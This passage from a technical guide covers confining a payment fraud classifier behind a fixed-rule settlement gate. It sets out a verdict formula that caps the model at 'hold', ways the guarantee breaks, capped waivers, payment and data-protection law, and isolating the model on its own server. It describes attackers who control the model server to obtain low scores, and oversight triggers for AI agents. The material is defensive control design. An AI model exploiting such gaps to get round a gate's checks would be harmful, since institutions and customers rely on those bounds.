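Burhan and colleagues argue for this separation because a model's weights can drift, its decision boundary can be impossible to audit, and a generative model can invent facts or give different answers to the same question. The last objection mostly doesn't apply to an ordinary risk classifier. A logistic regression with fixed weights always returns the same score for the same inputs. But it is hard to list in advance which payments it will stop, and that set changes each time engineers retrain it. Fixed rules avoid this problem, and a guardian can understand them.

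Burhan and colleagues state that they have no empirical results. Deciding 99% of payments in under 15 milliseconds is a design goal, and the separation between the language model and the ledger has no machine-checked proof. The limitations they list include guardians who do not respond and merchants who misstate their category.

The cost of leaving the model out depends on what the rules can catch without it. Without the model, the institution in the running example would release another €60,000 of fraud a day under its present rules. It could copy FST Pay and hold every payment to a new payee, which would stop many payments by deceived customers. But if 5% of its transfers went to new payees, that rule would hold 5,000 payments a day, compared with about 230 for the classifier. Someone would also have to approve the held payments, and most adults have no guardian who could do so.

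### Let the model only make the verdict stricter

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues ways of combining language models with fixed rules. In its Fail-Safe Union pattern, every source assesses a payment, and the strictest result applies. Rules can check amounts and blocked accounts, while a language model can detect a payment description that pressures a clerk not to call back. Neither can cancel a warning from the other. Designers of access-control systems call this principle deny-overrides.

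The pattern suits cases where a wrongly strict verdict costs much less than a wrongly lax one, and where a cautious verdict is not the end of the matter. A hold meets the second condition because a person can review it, but a refusal does not. For settlement, it is therefore safer to add a cap to the pattern, so that the model can cause a hold but never a refusal. With the verdicts in rising order, release = 0, hold = 1 and refuse = 2, the gate computes

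final = max(rules, min(model, hold))

A classifier with a single threshold recommends only release or hold, so the cap changes nothing. It matters when a vendor's product returns "block", or when an attacker controls the output. These are all the possible cases:

| Rules | Model | min(model, hold) | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Release | Release |
| Release | Hold | Hold | Hold |
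| Release | Refuse | Hold | Hold |
| Hold | Release | Release | Hold |
| Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Hold | Refuse | Hold | Hold |
| Refuse | Release | Release | Refuse |
| Refuse | Hold | Hold | Refuse |
| Refuse | Refuse | Hold | Refuse |

The model changes the outcome in only two of the nine cases. In both, the rules would release the payment, but the model's verdict causes the gate to hold it. When the rules would hold or refuse a payment, the result is the same for all three model verdicts.

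The larger of two numbers is never smaller than either, so final ≥ rules for every possible model output. If the rules return hold or refuse, the final verdict is at least hold, and the gate cannot release the payment. Since min(model, hold) is never more than hold, the final verdict is refuse only when the rules return refuse. Neither result depends on the model's accuracy. How to count a missing model output during an outage is a separate choice, but no choice can make the verdict laxer than the rules.

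When staff cancel a model hold, the gate replaces the model's verdict with release. Since max(rules, release) = rules, the payment goes back to the rules' verdict and never to a laxer one. The gate should run the rules again at that point, for the reason Kurz and colleagues give for a fresh check at commitment. Suppose the gate holds the tenant's €500 at 10:00 because of the model's verdict, another bank reports the payee's account as a mule account at noon, and an analyst decides at 14:00 that the payment looks honest. The rules' verdict is now refuse, and the analyst's decision does not change it.

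Taking the strictest verdict is safer than adding up weighted scores. Suppose release counts as 1 and refuse as 0, and the gate releases any payment that averages above 0.5. If the rules refuse a payment and two models would release it, the average is 0.67 and the gate releases it. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that other checks can override a block in this way. When the gate takes the strictest verdict, adding a check can never make the verdict more permissive, provided that no check alters the payment.

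Adding models leads to more holds. Two independent models, each with the running example's false-positive rate of 0.2%, would together flag about 400 honest payments a day, and five would flag about 1,000. Handschuh and colleagues warn that false alarms add up and that designers must measure the hold rate.

The measured results for Fail-Safe Union come from a hackathon entry, an agent that paid invoices with the help of a small language model. Handschuh and colleagues took the figures from files in the entry's repository and did not rerun the tests. In both tests the invoices that should have gone unpaid were paid at these rates:

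| Test | Model alone | Fixed checks alone | Strictest verdict of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of them bad | 178 of 300 | 89 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Blind test, before the developers added further checks | 337 of 600 | 174 of 600 | 29 of 600 |

The blind test is the better guide to new cases because nobody could have fitted the checks to it. The combined system still paid 4.8% of the bad invoices. If the model and the checks had made their mistakes independently, about 16% would have got past both, so the two tended to miss different invoices. The pattern depends on this, because a model that misses the same frauds as the checks would put more payments on hold without stopping any more fraud.

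In the test with 500 invoices, the combined system also held 7 of the 200 legitimate ones (3.5%), while the model alone held 2. In the running example, a 3.5% rate would mean holding about 3,500 legitimate payments a day. An invoice desk may be able to tolerate that rate, but a retail payment system would need a far more selective model.

Handschuh and colleagues advise against the pattern when both kinds of error are about equally harmful, or when the strict verdict is itself dangerous, as with a withheld emergency call. A payment for urgent medical treatment is a similar case, and keeping the hold short with a quick route to a person matters more there than catching a few extra frauds.

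### How the guarantee fails

The proof compares the final verdict with the rules' verdict. It protects customers only if the rules would have given the same verdict without the model, and several ordinary changes to a payment system break this condition.

A rule that uses the score can let the model release a payment that the rules would otherwise hold. For example, suppose a rule holds any payment above €1,000 to a new payee, and engineers reduce its false alarms by adding "and the score is above 0.01". A fraudulent payment of €5,000 with a score of 0.001 now passes. The formula still holds, but the model has changed the rules' verdict before the gate applies the formula. The dependence can also be indirect, as when one program saves the score as a customer risk rating and a rule uses that rating a week later. An engineer can test for direct dependence by submitting the same payment with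 many different scores and checking whether the rules' verdict changes.

Handschuh and colleagues describe a related fault, Silent Rule Override, in which code outside the rules changes a verdict before it reaches them. They found it in a comparison system built for the same hackathon. When the model's answer was unclear, a text-matching function turned it into a yes or a no, and when the model was unreachable, the system recorded a yes.

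Institutions may also loosen the rules because they have a model. If managers raise the €1,000 daily limit for new payees to €5,000 because they think the classifier covers the risk, a deceived customer with a low score can lose five times as much on the first day. The final verdict is still at least as strict as the new rules, but it is less strict than the old ones. The institution should therefore keep the earlier rules on record and justify any change without relying on the model. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend that the team responsible for a customer-facing agent's performance should not be the sole owner of its financial limits. The same separation suits the team that runs a classifier, since that team has a reason to want fewer fixed rules.

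A low score can also let a payment skip a check. An institution might let payments scoring below 0.0005 skip a slow search of the mule-account list. The gate then treats those payments as if the full rules had released them, though it never applied all of those rules. The institution can prevent this by running every check on every payment and holding any payment with an unfinished check.

A model that alters the payment causes a similar problem. Suppose a routing program splits a €2,700 transfer into three of €900 because each part scores lower. If a €1,000 limit applies to each payment separately, all three may pass when the original would have failed. The rules therefore have to apply to the customer's original order as well as to each payment the gate is about to send.

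A less obvious failure is that a hold on one payment can cause the gate to release a later one it would otherwise have stopped. The proof assumes that the rules are applied to the same records with and without the model, but a hold changes the records. Suppose a customer with a €1,000 daily limit for new payees sends €800 and then €500. Without the model, the gate releases the €800 and stops the €500. If the model causes a hold on the €800 and the limit counts only settled payments, the gate releases the €500. Counting held payments towards the limit prevents this. If staff later refuse the €800, they free that part of the limit and the €500 can go through, but the total never exceeds €1,000. The contract of Kurz and colleagues does not reserve capacity for a held payment, so a designer who combines it with this formula has to add the reservation.

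### Guarantees that hold for any prediction

Computer scientists study a more general version of this problem under the name of learning-augmented algorithms, which use predictions that may be wrong but still have proven limits on their performance. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, survey the field. They distinguish consistency, the performance when the prediction is exact, from robustness, a limit that holds for every possible prediction. In symbols, an algorithm is r-robust if, for every problem I and every prediction ŷ,

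expected cost(I, ŷ) ≤ r · OPT(I)

where OPT(I) is the lowest cost achievable with full knowledge of the future.

The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for B, without knowing how long the season will last. By following a simple rule that ignores forecasts, she never pays more than twice the optimum. With a forecast, she chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. If the forecast is at least B days, she buys at the start of day λB, and otherwise at the start of day B/λ, rounding up in both cases. She then pays at most 1 + λ times the optimum if the forecast is exact, and at most 1 + 1/λ times the optimum however wrong it is.

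For B = 100 and λ = 0.5, these limits are 1.5 and 3. Suppose the skier waits until day 200 to buy because the forecast is for a short season. If the season lasts that long, she has paid 199 in rent and 100 for the skis, when buying on the first day would have cost 100. At λ = 0.1 the limits are 1.1 and 11, so in this problem a skier who benefits more from good predictions also risks more harm from bad ones.

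The gate's guarantee resembles robustness because its proof covers every model output, so a faulty update or a switch to another vendor cannot invalidate it. Zhao and colleagues note that a theorem still holds after a model is replaced if the theorem covers arbitrary predictions or if the new model meets all of the theorem's assumptions. A guarantee that assumed a detection rate of 60% would need new evidence after every retraining.

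But the gate's guarantee covers releases, not the total cost that robustness concerns. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating operational safeguards, such as fallbacks and circuit breakers, as if they came with a proven limit on cost. To see the difference in the running example, suppose that a needless hold costs H and a missed fraud 99H, as in the earlier threshold example, and that staff recognise every fraud they review.

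| Model | Missed frauds | Needless holds | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, fixed rules alone | 50 | 0 | 4,950H |
| The classifier on a normal day | 20 | about 200 | about 2,180H |
| The worst possible model | 50 | 99,950 | 104,900H |

The worst possible model releases no payment that the rules would have stopped, but it costs about 21 times as much as having no model because it holds every honest payment. A hold budget of at most K payments a day limits the cost to 4,950H + KH. Both the maximum rule and the hold budget are needed to limit the cost regardless of what the model predicts.

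### Let the model relax some checks within a cap

The main argument for letting a low score waive some checks is that a model that can only add holds cannot help honest customers whom the fixed rules stop by mistake. European law, for example, allows payments to skip strong authentication if a risk analysis rates them as low-risk. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar approach to real-time card-fraud screening, in which the model approves or declines payments in milliseconds, but only within preset rules, and software blocks anything outside them.

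To do this safely, a designer has to divide the rules into core rules, which no score can affect, and waivable ones. The gate then computes

final = max(core, waivable, min(model, hold))

and a waiver replaces the waivable rules' verdict with release. The core rules keep their full guarantee. For the waivable rules, the guarantee is weaker: a wrong or malicious score can release payments that they would have stopped, up to whatever cap the institution has set on waivers.

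Aldridge and Krawciw explain that a confidence threshold cannot serve as that cap because it depends on the model's confidence, and the cap must limit the damage when the model is confidently wrong. An attacker who controls the model server can return any score, so requiring a score below 0.0001 for a waiver does not stop them. A limit of €2,000 per payment and €100,000 a day would still limit the damage, provided that the gate tracks the totals.

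The cap also limits how much the model can help honest customers. Suppose a waivable rule holds 1,000 honest payments a day, each between €1,000 and €2,000 and averaging €1,500. With a daily cap of €100,000, the model can waive about 67 of those holds. A cap of €1 million would let it waive about 670, but an attacker could then release up to €1 million a day in payments that the rule would have stopped. A higher cap therefore increases both the benefit of a good model and the possible loss from a bad one, which is the same tradeoff that λ controls for the skier.

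Managers may want to raise the cap after a year with few problems. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* treats a good record as evidence for giving a classifier more authority, but never as enough to grant it automatically. An increase needs documented human approval, a time limit, later recertification, and tests under stress or attack. This caution is particularly important in payments because a criminal who can obtain low scores may wait for the cap to rise before using them.

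A waiver may pass Aldridge and Krawciw's test because the institution has capped its consequence, yet fail the test in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* because nobody can reverse a final transfer. An institution should therefore count the whole daily cap as money it could lose and allow waivers only if it would accept that loss. Waiving a request for further authentication on a €20 payment can meet this standard, but waiving the mule-account check on a €20,000 payment cannot, and that check belongs among the core rules.

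## Check what the law says about delaying and refusing payments

In the running example, a hold is the strongest action that a score can trigger on its own, and payment law limits how long a hold can last. That limit determines how long staff have to review a flagged payment before the gate must release or refuse it.

| Payment | Who may hold it | Grounds | Longest delay | Whom the institution must tell |
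|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ordinary euro transfer | The payer's bank | None needed within the normal deadline | The payee's bank must have the money by the end of the next business day | The payer, if the bank refuses |
| EU, instant euro transfer | Nobody, beyond the seconds an automatic check takes | None | 10 seconds from the order to the payee's account | The payer, on whether the money arrived |
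| UK, domestic sterling transfer | The payer's bank | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer | The end of the fourth business day after the order | The payer, with reasons, by the end of the next business day |
| Brazil, outgoing Pix payment | The payer's institution | Suspicion of fraud | 30 minutes by day, 60 at night | The payer, on the outcome |
| Brazil, incoming Pix payment | The payee's institution | Suspicion of fraud | 72 hours | The payee, immediately |

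### Ordinary and instant transfers in the European Union

The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since 2018, sets the next-business-day deadline. If the tenant orders her €500 transfer on Monday morning, the landlord's bank must have the money by the end of Tuesday. Her bank needs no special ground for a hold that ends in time. A two-hour hold easily meets the deadline, but a hold that begins on Monday evening must end before the payment system's last cut-off on Tuesday.

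PSD2 is stricter about refusals. If an order meets all the conditions in the customer's contract, her bank may refuse it only if another law forbids the payment. A bank that wants to refuse suspicious payments must therefore make suspicion a ground for refusal in the contract. It must notify the customer of a refusal at the earliest opportunity and give the reasons if possible, unless another law forbids it. These duties are another reason to leave refusals to fixed rules and staff, because a customer can't act on an explanation that gives only a risk score, such as 0.03.

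Instant transfers leave no time for a person to review them. Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024, the payee must have the money within 10 seconds after the payer's bank receives the order, at any hour on any day. Banks in the euro area have had to offer sending and receiving since October 2025, and those in other member states have until 2027. If the institution in the running example added instant payments, its formula would still return "hold" for some of them, but the gate could not lawfully hold a payment long enough for an analyst to review it.

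The institution could rely on rules alone for instant payments. Alternatively, it could refuse flagged payments and offer to send the money as an ordinary transfer, which staff would have time to check. Refusing payments stops more fraud, but it lets the score trigger refusals, which the previous design did not allow. The institution would need a contract term that permits such refusals and a separate cap on their number.

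A bank can also gain time by scoring the payment before the customer authorises it, because the 10 seconds start only when the bank receives the order. The Regulation already requires the bank to have the payee's name checked against the account number at that stage and to warn the customer if they don't match. If the risk score is high, the bank could add another warning or ask the customer a question.

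The same Regulation lets customers set a maximum amount for instant transfers, per day or per payment. The bank must not execute an order that exceeds this maximum, whatever the risk classifier's output.

### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU has agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that will replace PSD2's conduct rules, but banks cannot rely on it to hold a payment in late 2026. Negotiators reached a political deal in November 2025. The member states' ambassadors approved it on 22 April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026), and the European Parliament's economic committee had approved it by 5 May (MLex, *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers*, 2026).

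The software vendor Finologee expected the Regulation to be published in the EU's Official Journal in the second half of 2026. According to HSF Kramer's *The new EU payments rulebook PSD3 PSR*, it enters into force on the twentieth day after publication and applies 21 months later. On that timetable, it would start to apply between April and October 2028.

The Payment Services Regulation will make transaction monitoring more important. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* describes a duty to run monitoring based on risk and customer behaviour, with scope for firms to share fraud data. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* adds that the duty includes real-time monitoring of instant transfers, and that a failure to monitor affects who pays for refunds. If an institution switches off its classifier and relies on fixed rules alone, and those rules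 do not monitor payments adequately, it may have to refund frauds it would not otherwise have paid for. The fixed rules should therefore include some behavioural checks, such as a comparison with the customer's usual amounts. The duty to monitor does not in itself settle how long a bank may hold a payment it flags, so a designer should check the published text for that.

### The UK's power to delay a suspicious payment

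UK banks also have to meet a next-business-day deadline. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let the payer's bank extend that deadline to the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. For example, the bank can delay a payment ordered on Monday until the end of Friday.

To delay a payment, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer brought about the order through fraud or dishonesty, and it must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. It can use the extra time only to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police, and decide what to do. By the same deadline, it must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything she can do to help, unless doing so would be unlawful. The bank is also liable for interest and charges that result from the delay.

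A flag from the classifier probably does not meet this test by itself. Only about 13% of the flags in the running example are right, and the cost formula can justify a hold when the chance of fraud is as low as 1%. Odds like these may justify looking at a payment, but a bank would struggle to call them reasonable grounds for suspecting fraud. A safer design splits the hold into two stages. The score can start a hold within the ordinary deadline, but only an analyst who has recorded specific grounds can extend the hold past it. If no analyst does so before the deadline, the gate runs the fixed rules again and applies their result.

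### Brazil's short hold and longer block

Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank, normally settles payments in seconds, but its rules leave time for review. According to *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator of fraud on Pix, the payer's institution can delay a suspicious outgoing payment while it decides whether to send it, but must decide within half an hour during the day or an hour at night. In the simulator, a payment that no analyst has reviewed by then settles by default, which the paper treats as the regulatory requirement. This conflicts with the advice of Kurz and colleagues to send an expired hold to someone more senior. In Pix, that person would have to act before the hold expires.

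Under the precautionary block, the payee's institution credits the money but prevents the payee from using it for up to 72 hours. The block begins after settlement, so it does not affect finality. It originally covered only individuals' accounts, but rules that took effect in February 2026 extended it to companies. The block can stop a mule from passing money on, but only if the receiving institution suspects the payment in time. Little is recovered after that. In 2025 the central bank's return mechanism recovered about 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims.

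Pix also has some fixed rules that must override the classifier. Transfers from individuals' accounts are limited to 1,000 reais between 20:00 and 06:00 unless the customer has raised the limit. Since 30 September 2025, an institution that has marked a customer as involved in fraud must reject every Pix payment to or from that user's account, except returns. A resolution of 18 September 2026 requires a well-founded suspicion for such a mark and makes the institution responsible for it. The mark lasts five years, but the customer can contest it and must receive a decision within seven days. Because a mark has much the same effect as freezing the account for Pix, the classifier should not be able to create one without a person's decision.

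### When a low score may waive strong authentication

EU law normally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments. The customer must prove her identity with at least two independent elements of different kinds, such as a password and a phone in her possession. Article 18 of the technical standards under PSD2, Delegated Regulation 2018/389, lets a bank skip this for a remote payment that it has assessed as low-risk. The amount must be within a limit, and the bank's overall fraud rate for that type of payment must be no higher than a reference rate:

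| Largest payment that can skip authentication | Highest fraud rate for remote card payments | Highest fraud rate for remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.010% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The bank calculates the fraud rate by dividing the value of fraudulent and unauthorised payments by the value of all payments of that type over 90 days. It counts a fraud even if it later recovers the money. It also counts payments that went through strong authentication, so it cannot look safer by reporting only the payments it exempted.

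The standards require a risk score for each payment, based on the customer's spending pattern and payment history and the locations of payer and payee. To waive authentication, the bank needs a low score and must also find no sign of abnormal spending, unusual device or software use, malware, a known fraud scenario, an abnormal location of the payer or a high-risk location of the payee. The bank can check several of these signs with fixed rules outside the model, so that an attacker who controls the model still cannot use it to waive authentication for a payment from an infected phone.

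The institution in the running example could not use the exemption. Even if its staff stopped every fraud that the classifier flags, it would still release €40,000 of fraud on €50 million of transfers each day, a rate of 0.08%. It would have to keep fraud below €7,500 a day to qualify for the €100 limit, and below €2,500 a day to qualify for the €500 limit. At the more realistic rate of 0.002%, or €1,000 a day, it would qualify for all three limits.

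The exemption resembles the capped waiver described earlier, but its caps take effect slowly. A bank must report to its supervisor as soon as its fraud rate exceeds the reference rate, but it only has to stop using the exemption in that band after the rate has stayed above the reference for two consecutive quarters. The standards set no daily limit on total exempted payments. A fraudster who can get low risk scores could therefore take money for months before the bank had to stop using the exemption, so an institution needs its own daily cap. It also has a financial reason to set one, because under PSD2 a customer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment for which her bank did not require strong authentication, unless she acted fraudulently.

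An auditor must review the method, the model and the reported fraud rates at least once a year. The figures may change under the new Payment Services Regulation, so the limits should be settings that staff can update without rebuilding the gate. Most of the regulation's technical standards are due 12 to 18 months after it enters into force, according to PwC Legal's *EU's new payments framework* (2026).

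### Duties on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR's recitals include fraud monitoring among the purposes for which a law may authorise such decisions. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

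Whether a hold is significant depends on its consequences. A two-hour delay to an online purchase is probably not significant, but a frozen account that leaves someone unable to buy food probably is. The gate cannot identify which of the 200 or so honest payments flagged each day would be significant to hold, such as the deposit on a house. The practical answer is to give every customer with a held payment a quick way to reach someone who can release it if the fixed rules allow.

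European data protection authorities expect that person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider the relevant data. An analyst who clears all 230 flags in under an hour would struggle to meet that standard. Using only fixed rules does not avoid Article 22 either, because a refusal by a fixed rule is also automated.

A vendor of fraud scores may have its own duties under Article 22 of the GDPR. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated calculation of a score is itself a decision under that article if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to fraud scores if the vendor's clients stop payments largely because of them.

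In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the equivalent of Article 22 with a looser rule that allows most significant automated decisions. People must still be given information about these decisions and be able to contest them and obtain human intervention. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority did not propose new rules for AI in the good-practice examples it published in October 2026. The regulator expects firms to apply existing rules and warned against treating human oversight as a formality.

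The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but that category expressly excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. A classifier that only screens payments for fraud is therefore outside the category. If the institution later uses the same score in decisions about overdrafts or loans, the exclusion does not cover that use. The EU has delayed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to a working paper submitted with GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*.

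### Model-risk guidance in the United States

On 17 April 2026, the US federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter that set expectations for how banks develop, validate and govern models. In the GOLDAi working paper, the company's founder, Malka Sprung, describes the new guidance as risk-based, non-prescriptive and most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Sprung discloses a commercial interest, since her company is developing a system for authorising AI actions.

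The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes, so it covers the classifier in the running example but not the gate's formula, which takes the larger of two verdicts. The gate still needs testing, access controls and a record of changes under the bank's software and internal-control procedures. A footnote also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) from the guidance and refers banks to their wider risk management for suitable controls. A bank that uses a language model to explain holds to customers would have to govern it through that wider risk management.

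The guidance does not cap what a model can do, whereas the US market access rule for securities brokers requires preset financial limits. A bank can use the guidance to validate the classifier, but has to set the hold budget itself.

### What the Financial Stability Board asks of firms

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published its final report on sound practices for AI on 15 October 2026. When it released the draft in June, the FSB (2026) said the practices were not intended as an international standard or a prescriptive approach. It described them as a menu on its consultation page (FSB, 2026). The final version is still a toolkit that firms can adapt to their own risks, according to HSF Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

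*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) lists the twelve practices in the FSB's draft. They cover strategy and accountability at the top of the firm, then the selection, testing and monitoring of each system. Most apply to a simple fraud classifier as much as to a language model. A firm should assess how important and risky each use is, at the start and later, and check that the data suit the purpose. It should also examine its vendors, including how concentrated the supply is and how the firm would keep working if a vendor failed. Examining vendors addresses the danger of a single vendor's model failing at many banks, although one firm's review cannot remove that danger.

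The practice on explainability is useful for a classifier made of hundreds of decision trees. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that firms should choose more explainable systems where suitable and feasible, or consider compensating controls. A hold budget and a deterministic override are good candidates for compensating controls, because neither requires anyone to understand why the model gave a particular score.

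The FSB is more demanding about AI agents. Its June draft proposed limiting what agents may do and requiring human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds (The Star, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). It also suggested that firms consider dual authorisation and restrictions on direct access to payment systems (TechInformed, *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*). Under the final text, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get a person's approval, and more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses (CNA, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*).

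The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that an agent's actions can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A classifier that only returns a score is not an agent, but a program that reads the score, contacts the customer and decides whether to end the hold could be one, even if the classifier has not changed.

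One of the draft's case studies shows another way to limit a model's power. A large bank's AI system monitors more than 80 million signals a day and proposes new fraud rules, which staff review before the bank uses them. Freas and colleagues report that the system now drives 75% of the bank's card-fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier. The comparison doesn't separate the system's effect from that of other changes over the year. The approved rules are fixed, so the bank can use what the model has found without letting it decide individual payments.

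Sprung asked the FSB to make this example a general practice, so that an institution would explicitly decide to permit any consequential AI action, and record that decision, before the action is taken. The settlement gate has a similar role. However, the proposal comes from one respondent and goes further than the approval triggers the FSB adopted.

### Which of the three controls the texts require

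In this table, "open" means that the text leaves the choice to the institution.

| Text | Isolation | Bounded actions | Deterministic override |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU execution deadlines | Open | Require a time limit on holds | Require the bank to apply the customer's own limit on instant transfers |
| UK power to delay | Open | Permits a longer hold, up to a fixed time limit | Open |
| Pix rules | Open | Permit holds and blocks, up to fixed time limits | Require night limits and the rejection of payments for marked users |
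| EU low-risk exemption | Open | Permits waivers, with limits on the amount and the fraud rate | Requires authentication if a listed warning sign is present |
| New EU monitoring duty, not yet applicable | Open | Open | Open |
| GDPR Article 22 | Open | Restricts significant decisions made without a person | Permits fixed rules, but restricts them in the same way |
| EU AI Act, for a classifier used only to detect fraud | Open | Open | Open |
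| US model-risk guidance, not binding | Open | Open | Open; fixed rules are outside its definition of a model |
| FSB practices, not binding | The draft suggested restricting agents' direct access to payment systems | Recommend triggers for human approval of agents' actions | Open |

None of the binding texts in the table requires an institution to run the model apart from the payment system. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which governs financial firms' IT systems in general, comes closer by requiring firms to limit access to what legitimate and approved functions need. Detecting fraud doesn't require write access to the ledger, so the model's credentials should not grant it. But a bank could comply while running the model on the same machine as the gate, and the reasons for separating them further come from engineering.

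## Isolate the model behind a small feature interface

The classifier's software is much harder to verify than the gate's. Engineers regularly retrain and replace the model, it depends on large third-party libraries, and files in some common model formats can run code when a server loads them. The gate rarely changes, and it holds the credential used to move money. If the two share a process, malicious code in a model file can use that credential without going through the gate's rules.

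### Least privilege and the Clark–Wilson model

Under the principle of least privilege, every program runs with only the access its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder explain in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that this mainly limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to check if someone misuses a privilege. A fraud classifier's job is to turn a short list of numbers into a score, so it needs no access to the ledger, the customer database or the internet.

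Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend denying access to anything that hasn't been explicitly permitted. If engineers writing firewall rules for the classifier's server list the permitted connections and forget one, the classifier stops working and somebody notices within minutes. If they list the forbidden connections instead, leaving out the ledger doesn't disrupt anything, so the gap can stay open for years.

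A small gate is easier to check for unwanted paths to the ledger. Normal use does not reveal these paths, so someone has to look for them by reading the code line by line. That is feasible for a few hundred lines of fixed rules but not for a machine-learning library.

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed the Clark–Wilson integrity model in 1987 for business records such as accounts. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that computer security had concentrated on the military's need for secrecy and neglected businesses' need for integrity. Their policy combines well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail. In a payment system, a well-formed transaction is a procedure that debits one account and credits another by the same amount. Only approved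 procedures such as this may change accounts, and each user may run only the procedures assigned to them.

In the running example, only the gate may run the procedure that posts a transfer, and the classifier may not run any procedures. Clark and Wilson also require an approved procedure to either turn untrusted input into valid data or reject it, whatever it contains. The classifier's response is untrusted input, so the gate has to check it before using the score.

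### Build the boundary in order

1. Run the classifier in its own process, on a server in a separate network segment. The firewall permits connections from the gate to the classifier, and the classifier cannot open a connection to anything.
2. Keep every ledger credential off that server, along with the passwords for the customer database and the gate's settings. An attacker who takes over the server then finds nothing there that can move money.
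3. Deliver the features as copies. A separate feature service reads the account records with a read-only credential and calculates the values, and the gate forwards them to the classifier. The classifier cannot query the records itself, so an attacker on its server can collect the values that arrive but cannot download the database.
4. Accept one response per payment, in one fixed format.
5. Set a time limit, such as 200 milliseconds. If no response arrives by then, the gate treats the score as missing and a fixed rule decides what happens to the payment.
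6. Have the gate check the response's size, fields, types and ranges before any other code reads the score. It treats a response that fails a check as missing too.

The 200-millisecond limit is realistic for a model of this kind. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system with the same limit that screens instant euro transfers for money laundering. On a laptop processor, it took 2.7 milliseconds for a typical payment and no more than 8.0 milliseconds for 99% of payments, including the time to fetch the features. However, the system keeps the model and the live feature data in one process, so the model is not isolated and the timings include no network trip between model and gate. Within one data centre, that trip usually takes about a millisecond or less.

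*Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) uses a similar separation for a language-model agent that trades cryptocurrency. Separate services fetch market data, propose trades, check them, execute them and keep the log, and the system treats every proposal as untrusted. Because the agent's job is to propose trades, its message specifies what to trade, in which direction and how much, but a fraud classifier's response needs none of these fields.

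The trading message also has an open-ended field for flags about how trustworthy the underlying data are, and the checking service can use these flags to adjust its limits. A settlement gate should take this information only from its own records, because an attacker who controls the model could set the flags.

### A sample interface

The institution in the running example could use these ten features:

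| Feature | Type | Range | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Integer | 0 to 1,000,000 | Euros, rounded |
| Amount divided by the customer's median transfer over 90 days | Decimal | 0 to 1,000 | Ratio |
| Time of day | Integer | 0 to 23 | Hour, local time |
| Time since the customer first paid this payee | Integer | 0 to 3,650 | Days (0 for a new payee) |
| Age of the payer's account | Integer | 0 to 36,500 | Days |
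| Time since the customer first used this device | Integer | 0 to 3,650 | Days |
| Transfers the customer sent in the past 24 hours | Integer | 0 to 1,000 | Count |
| Share of the money received in the past 24 hours that the customer has sent on | Integer | 0 to 100 | Per cent |
| Customers who first paid this payee in the past 7 days | Integer | 0 to 10,000 | Count |
| Time since the feature service last received account data | Integer | 0 to 86,400 | Seconds |

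If a value is above its range, the feature service sends the maximum. Several features correspond to risk factors in the laundering schemes simulated in the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025), such as new accounts, abrupt changes in behaviour and money that moves on quickly. The hub is the technology research arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

The response has four fields:

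| Field | Type | What the gate accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | Integer | The random number the gate sent with the features |
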